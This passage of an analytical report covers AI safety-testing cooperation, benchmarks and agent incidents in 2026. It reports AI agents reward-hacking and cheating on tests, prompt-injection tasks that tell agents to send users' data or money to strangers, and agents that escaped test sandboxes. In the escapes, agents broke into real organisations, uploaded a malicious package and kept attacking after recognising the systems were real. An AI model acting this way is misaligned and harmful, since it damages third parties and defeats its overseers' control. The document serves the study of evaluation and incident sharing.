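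Anthropic's unfamiliarity with OpenAI's models caused the opposite problem. It had built its testing software for Claude, and in the long conversations it put tool requests in the ordinary text instead of using OpenAI's dedicated mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6 per cent of all conversations, almost certainly for that reason. The software also discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns, which may have hurt o3 and o4-mini most. It could not run o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model. Bowman and colleagues think these problems affected the complicated deception scenarios more than the results on misuse or flattery. Neither company offered its figures as a precise ranking.

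Timing limited what the exercise could change. By the time the reports came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.1, so most of the findings were about models the companies were already replacing. Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and require expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought releasing test materials would reach more groups with less effort.

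OpenAI and Anthropic came close to an agreement to test each other's models again but did not complete it, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* (September 2026). Without an agreement, each new round depends on both companies choosing to spend the time, and either can withdraw when it is busy or has a model whose results would be embarrassing.

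### How to build a shared test

OpenAI concluded that common software and standards would make such exchanges easier, and that government institutes were well placed to help. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes had already formed for this purpose in November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The British government announced the change in DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

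The Network's third joint exercise, published in July 2025, tested *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. The exercise aimed to find better, shared ways to test agents, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led the work on cybersecurity. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain the choices behind the fraud and leak tests, and were more interested in the method than in the models' scores.

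The team assembled 79 fraud tasks and 79 leak tasks, mostly from seven public collections, and Kenya's institute wrote ten new ones about fraud. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the request was innocent, but a file contained hidden instructions to send the user's data or money to a stranger. Others were innocent but risky, such as emailing someone when the address book contains two people with the same name.

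Some of the public collections were for chatbots, so the team changed the prompts from "how can I do this" to "do this for me". A model might explain a fraud but refuse to commit one, or the reverse, so this small edit can change the result. The institutes also translated the tasks from English into eight languages and had native speakers check the translations. A LessWrong post, *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, describes four scenarios in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic could cheat, and reports that the amount of cheating depended heavily on the prompt's wording.

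The agents used simulated tools, so a successful fraud harmed nobody. In some of the original collections, a language model made up each tool's reply, so two agents taking the same step could see different things. The team replaced these with tools that gave fixed replies. The fixed tools were less realistic, but they gave models the same conditions in every language.

A model that fails occasionally looks much worse if testers check whether it fails at least once in several attempts. If the chance of failure in each attempt is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

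| Chance of failure in one attempt | At least one failure in 5 | At least one failure in 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 41% | 79% |
| 30% | 83% | 99.5% |

Two groups could test the same model, see the same behaviour and correctly publish figures of 10 and 79 per cent because they allowed different numbers of attempts. A reader who missed that difference might think that one group had tested a much more dangerous model.

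An agent passed a harmful request only if it refused outright, so partly carrying out the harm counted as a failure. It failed an innocent request if it refused. An agent that refused everything would pass every harmful task and fail every innocent one, but another group that ran the same tasks and looked only for harm would give it a perfect score.

Technical faults can also distort the score. Seah and colleagues divide passes by all tasks, including those that went wrong for technical reasons. Suppose an agent passes 60 tasks out of 100, fails 20 and hits technical faults in the other 20. Its pass rate by this formula is 60 per cent, but a group that left out those last 20 would report 75 per cent. A model could therefore look less safe simply because the testers had connected its tools badly. In the Anthropic exercise, 6 per cent of conversations had tool errors, so the rule for counting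 them matters.

Two language models judged every run, and human annotators also checked each one. The team measured how often a judge and the humans disagreed about whether the agent had passed. This disagreement rate can leave out large errors or overstate their effect. A judge that mistook a completed fraud for an attempted one would not raise the rate, because both count as failures. A judge that wrongly passed ten agents in 100 and wrongly failed ten others would disagree with the humans 20 per cent of the time but still report the correct overall pass rate. The annotators could also see the judges' verdicts, which may have made them agree with the judges more often.

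The Network improved its methods from one exercise to the next. The second exercise used one AI judge, and the third used two because the institutes had found it useful to compare models. The annotators also recorded more about the quality of each answer. For the fraud and leak strand, Singapore ran the main tests and gave the others a marking guide, while France and South Korea tried their own variations. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes that three members ran the cybersecurity tests. The institutes had separate staff and governments but learned from much of the same work, as a high spillover share θ requires.

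### Writing down what the institutes agree on

The Network first published a list of practices its members agreed on and questions they had not settled, which NIST announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Its first full guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), followed in July 2026, twenty months after the Network was founded. The guide is mainly for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic scoring, and it covers the work from choosing a test to finding faults in the results.

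Evaluators should first state what they want to measure and how they would use the result. They should then read some of the questions in a candidate test, because the questions may measure less than the title suggests. A test that every leading model passes is no use for comparing them.

When evaluators compare models, they should always score the answers in the same way. The prompts needn't always match, because a prompt that suits one model may confuse another. To find out the most each model can do, evaluators may need to write a different prompt for each. A setup designed for one model can cause trouble when used with another, as Anthropic found with OpenAI's tool format.

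Choosing the best of several prompts can make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose a tester tries 20 equally good prompts on 50 questions, and the model's true score is 50 per cent. Luck typically shifts each result by about seven percentage points. If it affects each prompt independently, the best one will score around 63 per cent. NAAIMES therefore recommends looking at two to five questions by hand, using 70 to 80 per cent of the rest to improve the prompts, and keeping the remainder for the final score. Testers shouldn't look at those final questions beforehand.

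This makes the result less biased but also less precise. A group with 200 questions might have 50 left for the final test, and a score of 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. NAAIMES treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, and a group with thousands of questions can keep more of them for the final test. Small groups would gain from sharing a large set, provided they all set aside the same questions for the final test.

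The guide also contains advice that people usually learn from experience:

- A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because of how the provider's computers process requests.
- Two companies can host the same model with different capabilities, for example because one has compressed it to save money.
- A short trial run should come before the full test, and its results should roughly match what others have published.
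- If a model remarks that it thinks it is in a test, evaluators should report this. If it doesn't, it may still have noticed.

The guide can't convey everything an experienced tester knows, but it turns some unwritten know-how into something any group can download.

Shared software can do more of this work. *Inspect*, developed by the UK's AI Security Institute, and *Moonshot*, which Singapore used for the joint exercise, send questions to a model, handle errors and record what happens. They also include many public tests. A test written for this software can keep its questions, tools and scoring separate, so a group can connect another model without rewriting those parts. NAAIMES expects fewer programming mistakes and easier replication when groups use such software instead of writing their own.

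Its records may be even more useful. A second group that gets only a score has to guess why a model failed, but a full transcript shows whether the model refused, misunderstood the question or couldn't operate a tool. It also lets the group check the judge's reasoning. Reading 100 failed runs from another group's test is probably the closest substitute for sitting beside the person who ran it.

Groups can't safely publish every transcript, because some contain dangerous chemistry or working jailbreaks. Published questions may also end up in the next model's training data. Canada's institute argues in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators should publish enough for others to understand and trust a result. It would still withhold sensitive details, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Another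 institute could receive those details privately, but a university team might not.

The 2026 guide leaves out much of what Anthropic and OpenAI tested in 2025. It does not cover agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards or tests of how a model is inclined to behave. It also gives no advice on building a new test or interpreting the results. UK AISI says the institutes plan to work on agents next. The institutes could agree on something useful because they started with the tests that were easiest to standardise, but developers still have little common guidance for the tests they find most difficult.

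### Evaluators who visit the developers

Written guides and software can't give outsiders access to a developer's internal systems. OpenAI let two non-profits try a closer arrangement, called an *embedded evaluation*. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, each sent one researcher. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

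OpenAI received a 61-page report on its monitoring system, while METR and Redwood published only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. In some earlier evaluations, outside evaluators could disclose what a developer had removed, but METR and Redwood could not do so here. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, although METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. METR and Redwood expected later evaluations to be more open.

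OpenAI learned a lot from three weeks of work by two people, but another developer with a similar monitoring system could learn only from the summary. In the nuclear industry, INPO tells all its members when a fault found at one of them is relevant to others. An AI evaluator could do the same without naming the developer whose system had the fault, if its contract allowed it.

Visiting evaluators can also carry what they learned about testing to the next developer, much as equipment suppliers probably did among chip makers. The Straits Times reports that developers fear these evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. A strict enough rule against that would also stop evaluators from passing on useful lessons about testing.

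A modest increase in sharing could be worthwhile. If visiting evaluators raised the spillover share from one third to one half (an invented figure), the extra cost in the earlier example of four equal groups would fall from 25 to 16 per cent. The evaluators would have to visit several developers to have this effect, because a group that examined only OpenAI would mostly help OpenAI.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced longer-term agreements with four outside organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* gives each one's task:

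| Organisation | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would notice |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training |
| Goodfire | Study models during training, to help find and correct faults |

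Depending on the task, outside evaluators may get source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and discussions with the people who did the work. Anthropic had much less access in 2025, when it could use OpenAI's models only through the public API. A developer may find it easier to give access to an outside evaluator than to a competitor, because the evaluator doesn't sell a rival chatbot.

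The agreements differ in how much other groups will learn from them. Goodfire will publish its findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce could find a mistake in OpenAI's tests that other developers also make, and might then recognise it quickly elsewhere. Apollo Research has already helped with testing between companies. It helped OpenAI design the deception tasks that OpenAI ran on Claude, and Anthropic thanked Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, for helping to arrange the 2025 exchange.

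Evaluators that depend on developers for access may be reluctant to criticise them. OpenAI can also choose whom to invite and which systems to open. It said the arrangement supported its commitments under the voluntary White House accord on AI that it signed in September. Having several evaluators with different methods gives some protection, since one may notice what another missed, but all four in this group still need OpenAI's permission to see its systems.

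### Why some models cheat more than others

If safety know-how spread freely, we might expect developers to do about equally well on the same test. Late in 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison that can be used to check this. The company's researchers write the tests, run new models on them and publish every result. One of the 17 tests measures reward hacking, the kind of cheating that Anthropic and OpenAI had studied in training. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated at an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, and the others from Gray Swan's page.

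| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Both had published research on reward hacking in 2025, and Anthropic had described how it used inoculation prompting to limit the damage. The scores are consistent with the explanation that a rival could read this research and still lack the practical knowledge to apply it, such as how to build training tasks that a model can't cheat on.

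Google's results make that explanation less convincing. Know-how should spread more easily within Google than between Google and OpenAI, yet Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Flash belongs to an earlier generation, so Google may have learned a lot in between. That can't explain the gap between Neon and Hydrogen, because Gray Swan dates their reports only six days apart. A difference in size, training or intended use seems more likely. Developers rarely publish the size of their closed models, so outsiders can't tell how much size matters.

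Companies' priorities probably differ as well. Google's models were the best at resisting *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3 per cent of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 per cent against Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 94.3 per cent against Nvidia's openly available Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Doing so well on a difficult safety test shows that Google has capable safety researchers. It may have put more effort into prompt injection because its models handle so many emails and web pages.

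The number of attempts affects this comparison too. If the 15 attempts were independent, a single one would succeed about 0.15 per cent of the time against Argon and about 17 per cent of the time against Nemotron. Nemotron's attack success rate is roughly 40 times Argon's over 15 attempts, but would be over 100 times Argon's for one. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true single-attempt figures will differ, but the size of the gap depends partly on how many attempts the test's designers choose to count.

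Another test of cheating gave a different order. *CheatBench*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, put Claude Opus 5.5 first at 11 per cent and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 second at 39 per cent, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Any OpenAI model in that ranking must have scored at least 39 per cent. *CheatBench* came out in October, before GPT-6.2, so OpenAI could have improved its models in the meantime. The two tests may also count different things as cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) counts skipping a verification step as cheating, which some people would call carelessness.

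The rankings agreed more closely on the worst performers. CheatBench gave Grok 78 per cent and Gemini 75 per cent, and models from both families were also near the bottom of Gray Swan's list. Two independent tests suggest that some widely used models cheated a lot in 2026. The tests don't show whether the developers lacked know-how or had put less effort into the problem.

An experiment could help to separate these explanations. Several groups could try to reduce cheating in the same open model, using the same published method and computing budget. If they all did about equally well, the published account would contain most of what a developer needs, and the gaps between commercial models would have to come from something else. If the method worked only for the group that invented it, the paper must be missing some important know-how. A group that failed could then visit one that succeeded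 and try again, to test whether people can learn that know-how in person.

### Training for the test

Shared tests give developers a target, which they may hit without making their models safer. NAAIMES warns that a model can score too high if its training included the test questions, or even just other questions in the same format. Suppose a model can solve 40 per cent of the problems in a test but has also memorised the answers to a random tenth of the whole test. It will score about 46 per cent, and the score alone won't show that it is inflated.

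Something similar can happen with jailbreaks. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, both Claude models resisted most of the older, well-known attacks but were vulnerable to harmful questions phrased in the past tense. Anthropic may have trained them against the well-known attacks without making them generally better at recognising harmful requests. A test using only old attacks would have missed this weakness.

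Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they stay out of training data, but this also prevents other researchers from checking them for mistakes like those in OpenAI's grader. It also holds public competitions with cash prizes, in which people attack anonymous models. These competitions supply Gray Swan with new methods and more varied ideas than one company's staff could have. In the competition of November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 1,179 of these people broke through a model's defences at least once.

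Keeping the questions secret also doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 per cent could mean that OpenAI has almost eliminated cheating, or that the model behaves better when a task looks artificial. Testers can make the scenarios more realistic and compare the results with behaviour in ordinary use. Usually only the developer has enough records of ordinary use to make that comparison, which is another reason to give outside evaluators access.

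A widely used test can also spread a blind spot. Suppose each test has a 30 per cent chance of missing a certain dangerous behaviour. If four groups design their tests independently, the chance that all four miss it is less than 1 per cent. If they all use the same test, the chance stays at 30 per cent however often they run it, because repeating a test only measures the same thing more precisely.

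Groups can use the same software and still test for different things. They could run a common set of tasks to make their results comparable, and add scenarios of their own that the others have not seen. For example, Anthropic's whistleblowing scenarios and OpenAI's password tests could both run in Inspect, with the same kind of records and a tool connection that suits each model. This would avoid much of the trouble the companies had in 2025.

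## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

Some safety tests are themselves risky. To find out how well a model can attack computers, evaluators hide secret data on one machine in a practice network and tell the model, running as an agent, to find it. The network should have no connection to the internet. In 2026, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI got out of tests or training runs and broke into the systems of real organisations.

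A warning could have prevented the later break-ins only if somebody had noticed the earlier ones in time and the news had led another developer to make effective changes. The break-ins alone therefore don't show that a divided field failed to pass on a useful warning, as the nuclear industry did after Davis-Besse.

### What happened, and who knew

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When it told others | Cause | Was the contractor Irregular involved? |
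|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models broke into three organisations | From April | 24 July | Irregular and the organisations it could reach on 27 July, the public on 30 July | Practice machines had internet access by mistake | Yes |
| Fourth Claude case | Date not given | After the first three | The public by 10 September | Not given | Yes, if "the same partner" means Irregular |
| OpenAI prototype entered an Australian government health site | June | Date not given | The Australian government in September | The model got round restrictions during training | None reported |
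| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code | 11–13 July | 20 July | The public on 21 July | The agents exploited an unknown software flaw | None reported |

OpenAI's August report, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, gives the company's timeline of the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

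Irregular, an outside company, ran the tests from which the first three Claude models escaped. The models were told they had no internet access, and according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew this was wrong until late July. Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it entered the real company's systems, where it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, and Mythos 5 used what it collected to get further into a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped once it concluded the system was real.

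Hamit (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic called this closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of alignment. The wrong instructions explain much of this. In two of its four runs, Opus 4.7 decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. But it kept attacking after recognising that the system was probably real, while the research model stopped. The faulty network doesn't explain that difference, and other developers could learn something from it about how their own models might behave.

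These events were rare. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six break-ins, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer with 10,000 similar runs would have about a one in three chance of seeing at least one, and a developer with 1,000 runs a 4 per cent chance. The true odds depend heavily on the test, since four of the six break-ins came from a single scenario. Still, a small developer could easily run such tests for a year without seeing a break-in, and would have to learn of the problem from others.

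Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that a far wider search by Anthropic later brought the total to four evaluations, all built by the same outside partner. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported in early August that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had engaged in sustained and potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations. The table therefore probably does not cover everything.

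### Could a warning have prevented the later cases?

The Claude cases have the most in common. If somebody had read the right transcript in April, Anthropic and Irregular could have disconnected the machines and avoided the break-ins that followed. But Anthropic hadn't noticed the problem in April, so it couldn't warn anyone. The two victims it managed to reach hadn't noticed either. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package, but PyPI presumably couldn't have known that it came from an AI test. The first failure was therefore in monitoring, and merging Anthropic with other developers would have helped only if the merged organisation had read more transcripts.

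Irregular could have done more than any developer to spread a warning, because a contractor that finds a fault in one customer's test can check its other customers' tests within a day. Irregular heard about the fault on 27 July, so it could have helped prevent only incidents after that date. It is unclear whether any other developer was using machines with the same fault.

The Hugging Face break-in had a different cause. OpenAI's agents got out through a flaw that nobody had known about, so even if Anthropic had announced in April that some practice machines were online by mistake, OpenAI could have checked all its own connections and found nothing wrong. A broader warning that agents attack real systems when they find a way out might have been more useful. An engineer who knew this might have set up an alarm for unexpected traffic and stopped the attack sooner, but nobody can show that OpenAI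 would have acted on the warning.

METR investigated the attack and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, apparently mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them. This looks like an extreme form of reward hacking, which OpenAI had already studied the year before. Its researchers evidently didn't expect so many agents to attack another company to cheat on a test, or didn't have controls that could stop them.

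The Australian case is the hardest to judge. A prototype OpenAI model got into a part of a health statistics portal that held private files. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the government about the breach three months later, in a message to a general email address that staff checked once a day. The article doesn't say when OpenAI found out. If OpenAI knew in June, it had several weeks to tighten its controls before the attack on Hugging Face, and the lesson didn't spread within the company. If it found out in September, neither OpenAI nor anyone else could have used the lesson in July.

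An announcement in June might also have led Anthropic to check its transcripts a month earlier and find the April break-in sooner. Whether that would have prevented another break-in depends on when the other Claude cases happened, and Hamit gives a date only for the earliest case.

Events after 21 July are better evidence in favour of sharing. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and found all three cases the next day, after missing the earliest for about three months. OpenAI's agents had escaped in a different way, but Anthropic still learned from the news what to look for. Anthropic then urged other developers to do similar reviews. A warning from one company can therefore help another find a fault sooner, even when their faults differ.

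The dates support faster sharing after discovery, but not a general claim that earlier sharing would have prevented the incidents of 2026. In the two cases where both delays are known, discovering the event took much longer than announcing it after discovery. Anthropic took about three months to discover its earliest case and six days to announce it. OpenAI took about a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its agents and one day to announce it.

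### Why companies hesitate to report

When a developer describes its mistakes in detail, regulators and anyone who wants to sue it can use that description against it. An Australian government review made 18 recommendations after the break-in at the health site. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), these include compulsory reporting within a time limit and possible changes to criminal law for serious misconduct. The review also recommended looking into protections for people who report incidents and near misses. But the government's plan for legislation, announced on 10 November, doesn't mention any limit on how officials could use reported information. Without one, a company's lawyers will probably advise it to report little more than the law requires.

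Reputation may be just as important. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and drew headlines such as Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026). A developer that searched less would have found less and looked safer. The number of reported incidents is therefore a poor way to compare companies until they all search equally hard.

Trade secrets are another obstacle, because a full account of an escape can reveal what an unreleased model can do, how a company tests it and where its monitoring is weak. Attackers could also use some of these details, especially before everyone has repaired the flaw. But other developers often don't need these details. Anthropic found its own cases after learning little more than that OpenAI's agents had reached the internet and attacked somebody.

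Developers can hide near misses more easily than break-ins because no victim complains. If an agent probes the edge of its practice network and fails to get out, the developer can fix the weak point and say nothing. Near misses are also likely to be much more common than break-ins. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks they would be the most valuable thing to share (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

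On 4 August, more than 120 technology organisations in an alliance led by the chip maker Nvidia proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential channel for reporting incidents and near misses. Members would analyse the reports together and publish tests and guidance for everyone. According to the draft, no single company should control the findings. Of all the 2026 plans, SAFE most resembles INPO, the US nuclear industry's safety body, though INPO also inspects its members and is backed by a regulator. SAFE's draft emphasises learning over blame or enforcement, so a company could choose not to report an embarrassing incident.

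### Does competition law stand in the way?

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those that fix prices, almost automatically. For most others, including joint research, they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines how this law could affect safety work between AI developers. It considers four kinds of problem, each listed here with an invented example.

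| Antitrust concern | How safety cooperation could raise it |
|---|---|
| Restricting output | Developers agree to delay their next models |
| Fixing prices | Developers agree on what to charge customers for extra safety checks |
| Dividing the market | One developer agrees to leave security products to another |
| Sharing sensitive information | A report about a test reveals a rival's launch plans |

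Felstead's examples of useful cooperation include sharing incident reports, testing each other's models, and pausing development when a model crosses a danger threshold. These carry very different legal risks. An agreement to pause limits what companies can sell, so it comes closest to the deals antitrust law exists to prevent. The main risk with an incident report is disclosing sensitive information, but a company can usually leave out launch dates, prices and customers' names without removing what others can learn from it. Publishing the report also looks less like collusion than giving it privately to two chosen rivals.

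Felstead argues that the possibility of an investigation can discourage cooperation, even if the companies would win in court. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice withdrew their 2000 guidelines on how competitors could work together. Anthropic asked the government for new guidance on safety cooperation the same year. The withdrawal and the request make the worry credible, but they don't show how often lawyers have stopped safety teams from talking to each other. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 under the law at the time.

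He proposes clearer guidance, or legislation modelled on existing rules for joint research and information sharing. Since 1984, American law has limited the damages for companies that notify the government of a joint research venture, as a consortium like Sematech could. If a court later finds that the venture broke antitrust law, they pay only for the actual harm instead of the usual three times that amount. A similar rule for AI safety would lower the risk of cooperating without making every agreement legal.

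The main argument against a wider exemption is that companies could use it for other purposes. If three leading developers agreed to slow down, researchers would have more time to study each new model, but the developers would also face less pressure to cut prices or improve their products. Outsiders would struggle to tell which benefit had motivated the agreement. A narrow exemption that covers particular kinds of information and requires a record of every exchange would be harder to abuse.

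In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to coordinate the pace of their work and suggested an exemption from antitrust law. Three days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not need an exemption to coordinate on safety. He pointed out that airlines already help each other with safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

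They may both be right, because they seem to have had different agreements in mind. Airlines exchange information about dangerous faults, and AI developers can probably do the same without special permission. But airlines that agreed to fly less would be in serious legal trouble, and Amodei wanted developers to coordinate how fast they improve their models. An exemption, or at least a clear statement from the government, seems prudent for that coordination.

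Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrower bill that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to copy their data. It would cover incidents like those of 2026 but not an agreement to slow down. By mid-September the bill had reportedly become part of an annual defence bill, though Congress looked unlikely to pass any AI proposal before the end of the year.

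### The Frontier Model Forum

Developers already had one private channel for sharing information, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum pays for independent safety research through a fund, and in March 2025 its members made a voluntary agreement to share information. Felstead notes that the public knows very little about how this agreement works. He thinks the Forum is useful for general principles and some exchange of information, but expects companies to learn more by working together directly.

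The events of July are a weak test. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July and announced this publicly the next day, so a private message through the Forum could have warned Anthropic only a few hours sooner. The Forum would have mattered more in June, if OpenAI already knew about the Australian break-in. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI told the other members anything then.

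### A planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then began to plan a body with more power. In July, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had proposed an American standards body for the most advanced AI. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* reports that the three companies had been talking since then. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they intended to set up the body themselves, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early 2027, and to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

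The original plan included the government. The White House considered a public–private body and drafted an executive order, but the order didn't win enough support inside the administration. The heads of Meta and Nvidia had also publicly opposed such a body. By early December there was still no news that the Authority had opened. Accounts differ on how far the companies had got in choosing a leader. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says they had approached two former White House officials, while a Chinese account says they had not yet formally contacted everyone on their list.

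That account, by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives the fullest description of the plan. The Authority would:

- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- support outside tests of models before release
- define how companies should carry out safety promises they have already made
- certify independent auditors.

In 2026 each developer decided for itself what counted as an incident, how far back to search and whom to tell. The reporting rules could solve this problem. The companies hadn't published any deadlines, but a common rule might, for example, require a company to warn the victim within a day, send other developers a short description within three, and publish a full account later. The rule would also need to cover searching for incidents, because a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident gives it no reason to look for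 one.

The planners modelled the Authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokerage firms fund and which can fine them or expel them from the business. FINRA's power comes largely from the law, since brokers who deal with the public generally have to join and a federal agency supervises it. The AI companies planned no government oversight for the Authority, and Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they hadn't said how it would enforce its rules. Lehane described voluntary standards as an immediate step that should supplement, not replace, compulsory federal rules.

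### Could the Authority favour its founders?

The Authority would decide which models are advanced enough to need evaluation. 李 reports that the first round would probably not include Meta and many developers of open models, but the Authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the Authority's rules will keep competitors out, especially developers of open models, who might have no say in writing them.

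This is a reasonable fear. If compliance costs $5 million a year, it takes 0.01 per cent of revenue at a company with sales of $50 billion, but 10 per cent at one with sales of $50 million. The founders could also write rules that suit the way they already work. For instance, a requirement to monitor every use of a model is much easier for a company that runs the model on its own computers than for one that lets people download it. Such a rule might still be justified, but the founders would have a financial interest in that judgment.

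Leaving small developers out of the first round spares them the expense, but it could also cut them off from the lessons. Suppose, using invented figures, that six equal groups each learn a third as much from another group's experience as from their own, and that the learning rate is 20 per cent. If three of them start to share everything with one another, their costs fall by about 12 per cent and the other three are no worse off. But if those three also publish less, so that outsiders learn only a tenth as much from the members' experience as from their own, the outsiders' costs rise by about 10 per cent. The club's effect on the rest of the field therefore depends on what its members continue to publish.

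Sematech faced the same complaint and soon dropped its early restrictions on outsiders. The Authority could be open from the start by sending incident warnings to every developer and safety group that needs them, including non-members. Giving seats to open-model developers and people from outside the industry would also help. The three companies had not yet settled the membership rules.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, raised a broader objection. He rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argued that each company should take responsibility for its own products. That would avoid rules written by rivals. But companies that look after only their own products have little reason to tell others when something goes wrong, and it was another company's announcement that led to Anthropic's discoveries in July.

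A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum raised a different doubt, saying that companies and politicians sometimes create a new organisation mainly to respond to public concern. The Forum already included all three founders of the planned Authority and had an agreement to share information. If its members weren't using that agreement to share information about incidents, a new body with no power to require them to share it might not change much.

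### The Paris call

On 9 November, governments and companies signed a declaration in Paris on incidents and evaluations. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the official French version. Signatories agreed to publish their evaluation results, except sensitive findings, in a standard format and to create a public collection that could include testing tools and methods. This could be very useful to university teams, which rarely see how developers run their tests.

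The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits signatories to information sharing and early warning in general, but it is more cautious about incidents. Signatories only recognised the value of classifying incidents in the same way, sharing timely information (including between AI companies), and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A developer could therefore sign without promising to tell a competitor anything by any particular date.

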